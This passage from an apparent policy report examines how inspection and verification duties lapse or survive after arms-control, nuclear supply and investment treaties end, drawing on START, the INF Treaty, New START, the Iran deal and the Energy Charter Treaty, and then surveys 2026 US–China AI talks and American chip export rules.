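| 2015 Iran deal | Planned for 10 to 15 years; Iran began exceeding them in 2019 | Planned for up to 25 years; Iran stopped most of it in February 2021 |

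### START and the gap after it

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, the treaty entered into force in December 1994 for 15 years and expired on 5 December 2009. The inspections had no separate term, so they ended when the treaty did.

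Finke's history of START omits this expiry. It goes from START to the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and then to New START, as if each had replaced the one before. But in the Moscow Treaty, as printed by Outlook India, the two governments agree that START "remains in force in accordance with its terms".

The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, so it depended on START. It required each side to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. The arms control expert Steve Andreasen told VOA (2008) that START had become the foundation for monitoring the Moscow Treaty. But START was due to end three years before the Moscow Treaty. Senator Richard Lugar recalled the Bush administration assuring the Senate that it had plenty of time to negotiate a new treaty or extend START's monitoring to the Moscow Treaty. It did neither, and from December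 2009 no inspectors checked the Moscow Treaty's limit.

The two governments could have extended START for five years, but only by keeping all of it. Russia wanted to deploy a new missile, the RS-24, with three warheads, but under START's rules it would have counted as a version of an older single-warhead missile. American officials worried about limits on missiles with conventional warheads and about having to share data from missile defence tests. Both sides found the inspections expensive, though each wanted to keep some of the monitoring.

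Talks about keeping part of it had begun in 2006. Russia insisted on a legally binding treaty that also limited warheads, and one Russian official said domestic law would not permit the monitoring without one. The Bush administration preferred voluntary notifications and visits. In October 2008 it offered to attach an informal system of visits to a binding treaty that repeated the Moscow Treaty's limits, but Russia rejected the offer.

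The Obama administration tried to negotiate a binding "bridging mechanism" to last until a new treaty was ready. The Washington Times (2009) reported that negotiators worked on it intensively for weeks but missed the deadline. Presidents Obama and Medvedev instead promised in the *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America* (The White House, 2009) to continue working together "in the spirit of" START. American officials explained that this did not make START binding after it expired.

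Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START for the United States, said he could think of four or five legitimate ways to bridge the gap after the treaty expired, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In *START Treaty Inspections Legislation*, Lugar (2009) proposed a bill that would let the President grant Russian inspectors privileges and immunities during that gap if Russia did the same for Americans. The bill could not have required Russia to admit American inspectors. LegiScan's *START I Treaty Inspections and Monitoring Protocol Continuation Act of 2009* (2009) records that it reached the Senate calendar on 20 November and went no further.

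The two governments had already agreed to end the most intrusive monitoring. American inspectors had spent 15 years at the gates of the Votkinsk plant, counting every long-range missile that left it. On 20 October 2009, officials from both sides signed documents to close the operation. The text that Scoop published required it to close by the time START expired or a later agreement replaced it. Congressional officials told The Washington Times that the Obama administration said it "got stuck" with a deal its predecessor had made. Paula DeSutter, who was responsible for verification under President Bush, replied that she had only sent Russia a proposal, which the new administration could have changed.

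The promise to work in the spirit of START preserved very little of the treaty's monitoring. In May 2010 the Congressional Research Service wrote that most observers had expected the two sides to continue at least some of it. Six months later Gottemoeller (2010), the chief American negotiator, reported in *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia* that there had been no data exchanges or inspections since the last American inspector left.

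New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, 14 months after START expired, and inspections under it began that April. The United States and Russia had signed the treaty on 8 April 2010, and the Senate approved it on 22 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). About ten of the 14 months passed after negotiators had finished the text. If Russia had accepted a clause in START that continued its inspections until a successor took effect, the clause would have covered the 14 months between the treaties.

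The fourteen-month gap in inspections before New START did little visible damage. In its first declaration under the treaty, Russia reported 521 deployed missiles and bombers, well below the new limit of 700. Gottemoeller, while urging the Senate to approve the treaty, had quoted the commander of American nuclear forces as warning that without it the United States would have to plan for the worst case. But fourteen months is a short time to expand a missile force, so the episode is weak evidence about what a longer gap would do.

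### The INF Treaty's 18 years without inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text* gives each side three years to get rid of its missiles and bars it from possessing any "thereafter". The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) describes the ban as indefinite, but inspections were limited to 13 years and ended on 31 May 2001.

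Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors also visited to check the initial declarations and watch missiles being destroyed. In total, the United States made 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors made 540. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, so inspectors spent the last ten years mainly checking that nobody had kept or rebuilt any.

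Stopping inspections early is less risky under a total ban than under a ceiling, because a single sighting of a banned missile proves a violation. Under a ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers, sighting another one proves a violation only if the observer has counted the rest. The United States also kept some access after INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001, because its inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk missile plant under START until 2009.

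The main violation of the INF Treaty came to light after its inspections had ended. The United States concluded from intelligence, without inspectors, that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the monitoring of the INF Treaty, START or New START. He counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the monitoring detected. This record cannot include violations that nobody has discovered.

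Detecting the missile did not settle the dispute over it. Russia said the 9M729 could not fly as far as 500 kilometres and put one on display in January 2019. American officials replied that nobody could determine the missile's range by looking at it on the ground. The old inspections might not have settled the dispute either, because inspectors visited sites that the parties had declared, and Russia did not accept that the treaty covered this missile.

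### New START without inspections or data

New START had a ten-year term that the parties could extend by up to five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the Trump administration offered a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office in 2021, President Biden agreed to extend the treaty for the full five years.

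Inspections under New START stopped while the treaty was still in force. The United States and Russia were each entitled to 18 a year, but they paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty but would stay within the numerical limits.

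The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension, and the United States denied that Russia had a valid legal basis for suspending it. According to NTI, the United States responded in kind by withholding its twice-yearly data, its notifications about the status and location of its forces, and its flight-test data, and by suspending inspections. Deep Cuts, an arms control research project, predicted that Russia's suspension would most likely last until the treaty expired in February 2026, and it did. By then the limits had been in force for six years without inspections and for about three without the exchange of data.

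In 2023 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered to discuss a successor to New START without preconditions, and Russia reportedly declined. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer inspections or data. President Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired before the two governments had formally agreed to the offer. Trump then called for a new, modernized treaty instead of an extension.

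No comparable exchange of data replaced New START when it expired, but some older arrangements continued because they were separate agreements. The State Department's *START Treaty* refers to a 1989 agreement under which each side notifies the other before major exercises involving heavy bombers. A 1988 agreement covers notice of missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe it. These notices reduce the risk that one side mistakes an exercise or a test for an attack, but they do not give the size of either arsenal.

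### What satellites can replace

Since inspections stopped, each government has depended on its own satellites, radars and other instruments that observe from outside the other's territory, which treaties call national technical means. These supplied most of the information even under START. According to the Congressional Research Service, the inspections mainly confirmed and added detail to what each side already knew. The United States and the Soviet Union had used no inspections under their first agreements on long-range missiles, in 1972.

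Satellite monitoring worked better under START because the treaty required each side to make its forces easier to observe. Article IX prohibited interference with the other side's satellites and most kinds of concealment from them. Under Article XII, each side could ask seven times a year for a display of mobile missiles or bombers. The other side then had 12 hours to bring them into the open and had to keep them there until 18 hours after the request. Article X required each side to broadcast the measurements from its missile tests, unencrypted in most cases, and to hand over the recordings.

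All these duties ended with START. The same satellites still passed overhead, but neither side had to open roofs for them or leave missile-test data unencrypted. New START restored some of the duties, including those on interference and concealment, but they lapsed again in 2026. Satellites are therefore a weaker substitute for inspections after a treaty ends than while it is in force.

Some limits are also harder to check by satellite. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and fairly easy to count. Mobile missiles are harder to count, and warheads are hidden inside the missiles. START's negotiators avoided having to count warheads directly by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. They counted the American Trident II as carrying eight warheads, although it could carry twelve. A satellite photograph could not show whether a submarine with 20 of these missiles held 160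 warheads or 240.

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. This made the limit more accurate and more dependent on inspectors, who could check a missile chosen at random. Putin's offer would have kept the warhead limit without the inspections. The United States could have seen whether Russia was building many more silos or submarines, but not whether it was loading more warheads onto its existing missiles.

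How much the end of inspections matters depends on what a government wants to know. Before START expired, some Bush administration officials argued that it was enough to know the general trends in Russian forces. American intelligence officials reportedly disagreed, saying that without START's cooperative measures they could not judge with confidence whether Russia was keeping to the Moscow Treaty. The intelligence officials seem right about verifying a specific number of warheads, though relying on general trends is reasonable for a government that only wants warning of a large build-up.

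### Why neither side could insist on inspections

A nuclear supplier can demand continuing inspections because it provided a reactor and fuel on that condition, and it can stop deliveries if the buyer refuses. The United States and Russia built their own missiles, and each accepted limits on its weapons in exchange for limits on the other's. Both sets of limits ended at the same time. If Russia had refused inspectors in 2010, the United States would have had nothing in Russia to reclaim.

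Inspections would also have a different purpose after the limits end. With no ceiling to verify, each government would give up secrecy only to learn about the other's forces. This can still be worth doing, because a government that knows less may plan for the worst and build more. But one side may give up more secrecy than the other. Russia was still producing land-based long-range missiles in 2009, while the United States was not. Russia had already withdrawn its monitors from the American plant at Magna, Utah, and considered the arrangement at Votkinsk one-sided.

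For a time, the United States was in a position closer to a supplier's because it paid to dismantle former Soviet weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme. It learned about Russian forces through this work, but its access depended on Russia wanting the money.

A weapons treaty can have lasting effects without a survival clause if it requires the parties to do something that is hard to reverse. The end of the INF Treaty in 2019 did not undo the destruction of 2,692 missiles, just as the end of a supply agreement does not undo a fuel delivery. The United States and Russia were then free to build new missiles, but that takes time and money and gives other governments a chance to notice.

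### The Iran deal's longer monitoring terms

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set different durations for different measures. Most of these periods began in January 2016, when the main sanctions were lifted.

| Measure | Planned duration |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 older-model centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent, a stock of no more than 300 kg, and no enrichment at Fordow | 15 years |
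| Monitoring of the rotor tubes and bellows used in centrifuges | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Additional Protocol | No end date once Iran had ratified it |

The longer terms were meant to deal with the risk of a secret enrichment plant. After 15 years, Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it wished in declared plants, where IAEA inspectors would have seen it under the comprehensive safeguards agreement. To enrich in secret, it would have needed centrifuges and uranium that inspectors did not know about. The IAEA would have monitored rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders in a centrifuge) and bellows (flexible joints in some designs) until about 2036, and ore concentrate (the raw material for enrichment) until about 2041. By following these from the start, it could have noticed if some went missing.

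These terms set longer periods within the deal but, unlike a survival clause, did not require monitoring to continue if the deal broke down. Governments regarded the deal as a set of political commitments, not a treaty. Its text recorded Iran's position that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", with no exception for monitoring. In American supply agreements, by contrast, the buyer promises to keep safeguards even if the supplier ends the agreement.

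The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019 but kept the extra monitoring for another year and a half. On 23 February 2021, under a law its parliament had passed in December, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures. Iran had signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, so had been applying it only provisionally.

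For a while Iran let the IAEA's cameras keep running but held on to the recordings, promising to hand them over if the deal was revived. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. The IAEA later said it had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate and could not restore a continuous record. Monitoring that depends on a running count is particularly vulnerable to such gaps. Inspectors who return after several years can count the rotors they are shown but cannot know how many Iran made in their absence.

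Britain, France and Germany began the process for restoring United Nations sanctions on Iran in August 2025. They say the sanctions returned on 28 September, but Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid. On 18 October, Iran declared that the Security Council resolution endorsing the nuclear deal had expired and that all its nuclear restrictions had ended. The two sides disagree about why the deal's obligations ended, but neither treats the terms that would have lasted until 2036 and 2041 as still in force.

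In the European view, older Security Council resolutions apply again. They require Iran to suspend enrichment and to give the IAEA the access it requests to resolve outstanding questions, and they have no fixed end date. These requirements are legally more demanding than the monitoring Iran accepted in the 2015 deal, but the IAEA now has less access in Iran than it had under that deal.

### The plutonium agreement Russia denounced

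One American–Russian agreement came closer to the nuclear supply model. Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, each country was to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme, or about 4,250 IAEA significant quantities. The purpose was to put the material permanently beyond military use, so an obligation that ended with the agreement would have made little sense.

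The US-Russian plutonium disposition agreement signed in 2000 appears to have included a clause requiring that plutonium that had reached a disposition plant stay out of weapons even after the agreement ended. The clause would have covered little or nothing in Russia. Disposal of the 34 tonnes had not properly begun there, and the two governments never completed arrangements for the IAEA to verify it. To protect the whole stock, the obligation would have had to start when each country declared the plutonium surplus.

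President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing a fundamental change of circumstances and unfriendly American acts. Russia also objected to an American plan to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead of using it as reactor fuel, because someone could later recover it. But Putin's decree stated that the Russian plutonium would not be used for weapons or any other military purpose, so Russia kept the agreement's central promise while suspending the rest.

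In October 2025 Russia withdrew from the agreement altogether. The government told parliament that American actions had changed the strategic balance and that Russia should no longer keep obligations to the United States over this plutonium. That argument is hard to reconcile with a continuing duty under the agreement. Russia could still observe the 2016 pledge as its own policy, but it could change that policy without anyone's consent.

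If Russia's argument from changed circumstances succeeded, it would end the whole treaty, and even a better survival clause would end with it. The United States could reply that the parties wrote the clause for the time after their cooperation had failed, so they had foreseen a breakdown in relations.

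## Why would a state accept obligations that outlast the agreement, and do they hold?

A government that accepts a survival clause agrees to keep meeting its obligations after it has received everything the other side promised, or even after the other side has stopped delivering. Suppliers have good reasons to ask for this, and buyers to hesitate.

### Arguments for survival

One argument is that a buyer that keeps the benefit of a deal should, in fairness, keep its conditions. In year 31, the buyer in the earlier examples still sells electricity from the reactor, which the supplier delivered on condition that the buyer use it peacefully and admit inspectors. The buyer can reply that it paid for the reactor, complied for 30 years and never agreed to a longer term. The strength of that reply depends largely on when the supplier asked for the longer term. A buyer that signed a survival clause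 at the start knew the terms and could bargain over the price, while a supplier that first asks for one in year 29 wants something it did not pay for. The argument does not justify inspecting a plant that the buyer built alone.

A supplier also can't undo the transfer, least of all what the buyer's engineers learned from running the reactor, so continued inspection is the practical substitute. But engineers who trained on a supplied reactor can design another, and item-specific safeguards won't cover it. A survival clause therefore guards mainly against the quickest route to a bomb, which is using the material already in the spent-fuel pond.

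If a supply agreement's obligations ended when it expired, a buyer that wanted a bomb could wait until then to use its accumulated plutonium without breaching the agreement. Such a buyer would have every reason to comply scrupulously for 30 years, so the supplier could infer little from its good record. Finke sees a similar problem in limits on AI training, since developers who expected a limit to lapse could prepare before it did.

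A survival clause cannot stop such a buyer. It only turns an otherwise lawful act into a breach, as would the irreversible safeguards agreements that Goldschmidt proposed. That might deter a government that values its trade, but not one as determined as North Korea's. The value of survival clauses depends largely on how many governments they would deter, which nobody knows.

Continued inspection also reassures neighbours that never signed the agreement. If inspectors stop visiting a site that holds tonnes of plutonium, the country next door may assume the plutonium is meant for weapons. A buyer with nothing to hide can invite the inspectors back, as India did at Tarapur in 1993, and opponents can argue that a voluntary offer is better evidence of good intentions than compliance with an old clause. It is better evidence when the offer is made, but a government can withdraw an invitation in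 a crisis, when its neighbours most need the information.

### Arguments against

Buyers object that a surviving duty is unequal, because the supplier owes nothing more while the buyer admits inspectors indefinitely. Many non-aligned governments make a related complaint about the NPT. Ford, the American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation until 2021, replies in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that each country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours also forgo them. His argument works for a treaty in which the neighbours make the same promise, but they promise nothing in a supply agreement. The supplier can more usefully point out that the buyer is still using the reactor, that the duty ends when the supplied items are gone, and that a buyer inside the NPT admits inspectors anyway.

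The clause also binds later governments. One signed in 2026 for a reactor that runs until 2096 will still apply 70 years later. Public debts and borders also bind later governments, and the two parties can always agree to drop the clause. A drastic change in a country's security is a harder case. Ford wants to deter almost every exit from the NPT, but he accepts that one could be justified if American alliances collapsed and a country such as Poland or South Korea faced invasion. He cites the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which he reads as permitting their use when a state's survival is at stake. This overstates the opinion, because the court said it could not conclude whether such use would be lawful or unlawful.

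Ford's example is still an argument against a rule that would keep every plant in a country under inspection forever, but it is a weaker argument against a clause that covers only supplied items. Under such a clause, the threatened country could still make weapons from its own material, though perhaps not in time. Ford also thinks it unfair to change the terms of exit for states that joined a treaty with an explicit right to leave. That objection doesn't apply to a clause in a new agreement.

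Another objection is that if the buyer owes inspections whatever happens, the supplier can stop deliveries with few consequences. India drew this lesson from Tarapur and tried to protect itself through the "corrective measures" in its 2009 agreement. The best answer is that inspections also protect third countries, which had no part in the supplier's breach and would suffer if the buyer responded by expelling inspectors. The Vienna Convention makes a comparable exception in Article 60, which does not let a state respond to a breach by suspending the rules in humanitarian treaties that protect individuals. A wronged buyer still needs a remedy, but drafters can provide one that leaves inspections in place, such as compensation or replacement fuel from another country.

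Finally, a buyer that dislikes the clause may refuse to sign. Ford wants suppliers to require the return of their goods if the buyer leaves the NPT, and would treat a refusal as a sign of possible weapons intentions. On that view, the supplier loses only customers it should not want. But governments also refuse out of national pride, or because a rival offers easier terms, so a refusal is weak evidence of intent. If the buyer then goes to a less demanding seller, it may face fewer inspections than if the first supplier had asked for less.

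### Research on exit clauses and participation

Researchers have studied how exit terms affect cooperation, though mostly for clauses on withdrawal and notice. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because a state that knows it can leave if the agreement turns out badly is more willing to join and to accept demanding obligations. But easy exit also makes the other members worry that their partners will leave, so they invest less in complying. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) describes a formal model with a similar tension, in which the possibility of exit lowers the level of cooperation worth agreeing to at the start, yet the best agreement still leaves some chance that a member will leave.

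The most cited figures on exit clauses come from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). In their random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations' published series, 60 per cent had an exit clause. That is about 86 treaties, probably the 86 agreements that later writers cite. Human rights agreements almost always had a clause, while more than half of the security agreements had none. The usual notice period was twelve or six months. Helfer cautions that most of the treaties in the sample were bilateral and that exit clauses may be more common in multilateral ones.

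Koremenos and Nau then asked why the terms differ. They distinguished the notice period from the waiting period, which is the time that must pass before a member may leave or give notice. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both, since no member could withdraw in the first three years and withdrawal then required at least twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023). Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each member gains by cheating while the others comply. They found longer waiting periods in treaties with a commitment problem, where a government wants to make its promise credible by tying itself to it for longer.

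A notice period resembles a short survival clause, because the departing state remains bound by all its obligations for some months after announcing its exit. The finding on enforcement supports part of the reasoning behind survival clauses, since negotiators do seem to delay exit where cheating is most tempting. The NPT fits this pattern poorly, because its members have an obvious enforcement problem but its notice period is only three months. Finke places a four-month period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements, so about seven in ten give longer notice than the NPT.

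Koremenos and Nau measured how governments design treaties, and their findings do not establish that longer notice brings in more members or that states honour duties after leaving. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) examined membership in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, using data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly for 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although there were few of these. They were also more likely to sign an agreement if they had previously signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause.

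This is some evidence against the fear that stricter exit terms drive states away, but it is limited. Peacock and colleagues observe that 24 months' notice is little more of a burden on a state than 12. Twenty years of inspections, or inspections with no end date, would be a much greater burden. Their main results also concern signature, which does not commit a state to ratify. The finding on familiar clauses may be more useful to a negotiator. If it holds outside environmental treaties, buyers will accept a standard survival clause more readily than one written specially for their agreement.

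Governments rarely give up every way out of an agreement. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) describes a larger sample in which 70 per cent of agreements provide for withdrawal. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, end date or escape clause (which lets a state suspend its obligations temporarily). A demand that a whole agreement last forever would therefore be very unusual. A survival clause is a smaller demand, because it keeps only a few obligations in force.

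The number of parties also affects how easily states can leave an agreement. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer treats the difficulty of leaving as something states bargain over, and argues that multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to make leaving easy. Nuclear practice fits this pattern. The United States can insist on lasting safeguards in each bilateral sale, but the NPT's negotiators needed reluctant states to join, so they made withdrawal easy.

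States also withdraw from agreements so rarely that they may not think much about withdrawal when they sign. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, but they affected only 191 of 5,416 agreements, or 3.5 per cent. A buyer that expects the relationship to last may readily accept a survival clause and resent it only decades later.

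### What makes a surviving duty effective

For obligations to outlast an agreement, its text needs to name clearly which ones continue, which items they cover and what event ends them. The Tarapur agreement did not do this, and each government interpreted it in its own favour. A clear text settles who is in breach, which makes it easier for other governments to agree on a response, though it cannot force a state to admit inspectors.

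The inspectors also need a mandate independent of the agreement that ended. The IAEA kept inspecting the Rajasthan reactors after Canada left because it had its own agreement with India, whereas American and Russian inspectors had no mandate once START expired. International organizations have a formal monitoring role in 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements in Koremenos's sample, compared with under a quarter of other security agreements, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book. But an international inspectorate is not enough by itself, because the IAEA's mandate under a comprehensive safeguards agreement ends when the state leaves the NPT.

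A state is more likely to keep admitting inspectors if it still needs something from abroad. India let inspections at Tarapur continue after 1993 though it had no clear duty to, partly because it wanted foreign fuel. North Korea had a clear duty to admit inspectors to at least one reactor, but it needed little from nuclear suppliers and expelled the inspectors.

These two cases suggest that dependence on the supplier matters more than the wording of the agreement, but they are too few to prove it, and the governments differed in other ways. India had other sources of plutonium for its weapons, so inspections at Tarapur were little burden. Dependence can also fade, as it did when Pakistan learned to make fuel for its Canadian reactor. A supplier that wants influence after a 30-year agreement expires has to consider what the buyer will still be importing by then.

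Some body must also be able to respond to a refusal. The Security Council has the legal power, but its permanent members have often disagreed. Ford blames Russia and China, which in his view tolerate proliferation that mainly threatens the United States and its allies. He proposes that like-minded governments act without the Council by preparing two measures in advance. They would pass laws imposing sanctions on any state that leaves the NPT after violating it, and allies would declare that such an exit threatens their collective security.

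Sanctions already written into law would avoid a delay like the one in 2003, but they would hurt only a state that trades with the governments imposing them. Ford would also let each government decide for itself whether a violation had occurred, which would help the departing state dismiss the sanctions as political.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

Arbitrators have closely examined the survival clause in the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investors in energy projects and lets them bring claims against the host government before an arbitral tribunal. A member can leave on one year's notice, but under Article 47(3), reproduced in IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform*, the treaty continues to apply for 20 years to investments that existed when the withdrawal took effect.

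Investment lawyers usually call this a sunset clause, as in the European Parliament's *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (2022), but other writers, including Peacock and colleagues, use that name for a clause that ends a treaty for all its members. The investment clause exists for a reason similar to the one for lasting safeguards. A power station or an oil field takes decades to repay its cost, and the host country keeps it after leaving the treaty.

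Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but the treaty's survival clause protects existing investments until 2036. Later that January, Italy refused to let the British company Rockhopper produce oil from a field off the Adriatic coast, after parliament had restored a ban on drilling near the shore. Rockhopper brought a claim in 2017. In August 2022 the tribunal held that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the investment and awarded about 190 million euros plus interest. The award depended on the survival clause because Italy had already left the treaty when it refused the permit. Under the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, Italy would have had no treaty duty to breach.

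In June 2025 a review committee annulled Rockhopper's award because one arbitrator had failed to make a required disclosure. The annulment was not based on the survival clause, and the rules allow Rockhopper to submit its claim to a new tribunal.

Solar investors also brought claims over subsidies that Italy had cut before it left. Article 70 would have preserved Italy's responsibility for those cuts. Investors who filed after the exit also needed the right to take Italy to arbitration, which the survival clause preserved.

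Russia never ratified the Energy Charter Treaty but applied it provisionally until October 2009. A similar 20-year rule applied when provisional application ended, and a tribunal hearing claims by former shareholders of the oil company Yukos ruled that investments made before that date remained protected until October 2029. In 2014 it awarded the shareholders more than 50 billion dollars for what Russia had done in the preceding decade. Russia has refused to pay, and the shareholders have pursued its assets through foreign courts.

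European governments wanted to stop such claims among themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that investment arbitration between a member state and an investor from another member state was incompatible with EU law, and in 2021 it applied the same reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty. In May 2020, 23 of the governments signed an agreement that terminated their bilateral investment treaties with each other, along with the treaties' survival clauses. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment (2024) recommends this method, which relies on the Vienna Convention's joint-consent rule, to other governments that want to end investment treaties.

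The Energy Charter Treaty was harder to deal with because it also has members outside the EU, such as Japan and Turkey. In June 2024 the EU and 26 of its 27 members, all except Hungary, issued a joint declaration and settled the text of an agreement among themselves. They declared that the treaty's arbitration article had never applied between them, so there was nothing for the survival clause to preserve. They meant this wording to cover pending cases, which an ordinary amendment would probably not have affected. The EU left the treaty in June 2025, but until 2045 it still owes protection to existing investors from the remaining non-EU members.

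Most arbitrators have rejected this kind of argument. In 2019 the tribunal in *Eskosol v Italy* refused to end a pending case because of an earlier declaration by EU members, reasoning that states should not be able to defeat an ongoing claim by reinterpreting the treaty. Investors can also cite Article 16, under which a separate agreement between members cannot reduce the protection the treaty gives investors. The governments answer that EU law takes priority between EU members. A tribunal sitting in Stockholm accepted an EU-law objection in *Green Power v Spain* in 2022, a rare exception.

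The outcome therefore depends partly on where an investor tries to collect. Courts inside the EU must follow the Court of Justice and refuse to enforce these awards. Courts elsewhere are not bound by that court, and in 2023 Australia's High Court upheld the recognition of an award against Spain, which was then still a member of the treaty. The convention that governs many of the awards requires national courts to enforce their financial terms, so an investor can try to collect from the state's commercial property abroad. A nuclear supplier has no comparable way to enforce a right of inspection, because the plant is inside the country that refuses entry. Neighbouring countries are in an even weaker position, because they have no claim of their own if the supplier and the buyer agree to drop the inspections.

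## What do proposed AI agreements say about leaving them?

As of December 2026, no agreement between states appears to give anyone a right to inspect AI chips or check what they compute. Exit terms for such an agreement exist only in researchers' drafts. These terms range from letting a country leave on four months' notice with no further obligations to requiring it to first hand over or disable its large AI data centres.

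### What governments had agreed by December 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI. The White House gave no start date for the channel and, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026), did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

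The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries might set up a system for reporting incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. These reports would resemble the missile-launch notices that continued after New START expired. The reports could be useful in a crisis, but neither side could check them by inspection.

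Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told The Straits Times before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A government can leave the dialogue without an exit clause by declining the next meeting.

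Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, so it is not an agreement between states. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, so a company could stop complying without having to withdraw.

### Conditions on exported AI chips

American export controls are the closest existing parallel to lasting safeguards on AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another restricted country.

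The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold.

The control can also apply after the sale, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppose a data centre in an allied country buys 2,000 H100s in 2027 for local customers and needs no licence. If it starts renting 1,000 of them to a company with a Chinese parent in 2029, it must then get American authorization. The supplier must warn the buyer of this when it sells the chips.

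This obligation comes from an American rule, so it does not end if an agreement with the country where the data centre is located ends. It lasts as long as the rule does, and the US government can change the rule alone. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule formally rescinded it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule also removed an authorization for approved data centres. Whether the conditions in an individual licence outlast it depends on how officials wrote them.

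The Commerce Department relies largely on paperwork to check compliance. It expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department's rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients there with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly.

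The chip rule lacks two elements of the nuclear system. Under a Section 123 agreement, the buyer's government itself guarantees that safeguards will continue, and the IAEA usually has its own agreement to inspect. Under the chip rule, the governments that host these data centres have guaranteed nothing, and American officials would need their consent to enter. The United States can withhold further chips and penalize companies that trade with it, which gives it influence over buyers that still want American hardware. As with nuclear fuel, that influence would fade if those buyers found another supplier.

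### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's exit terms

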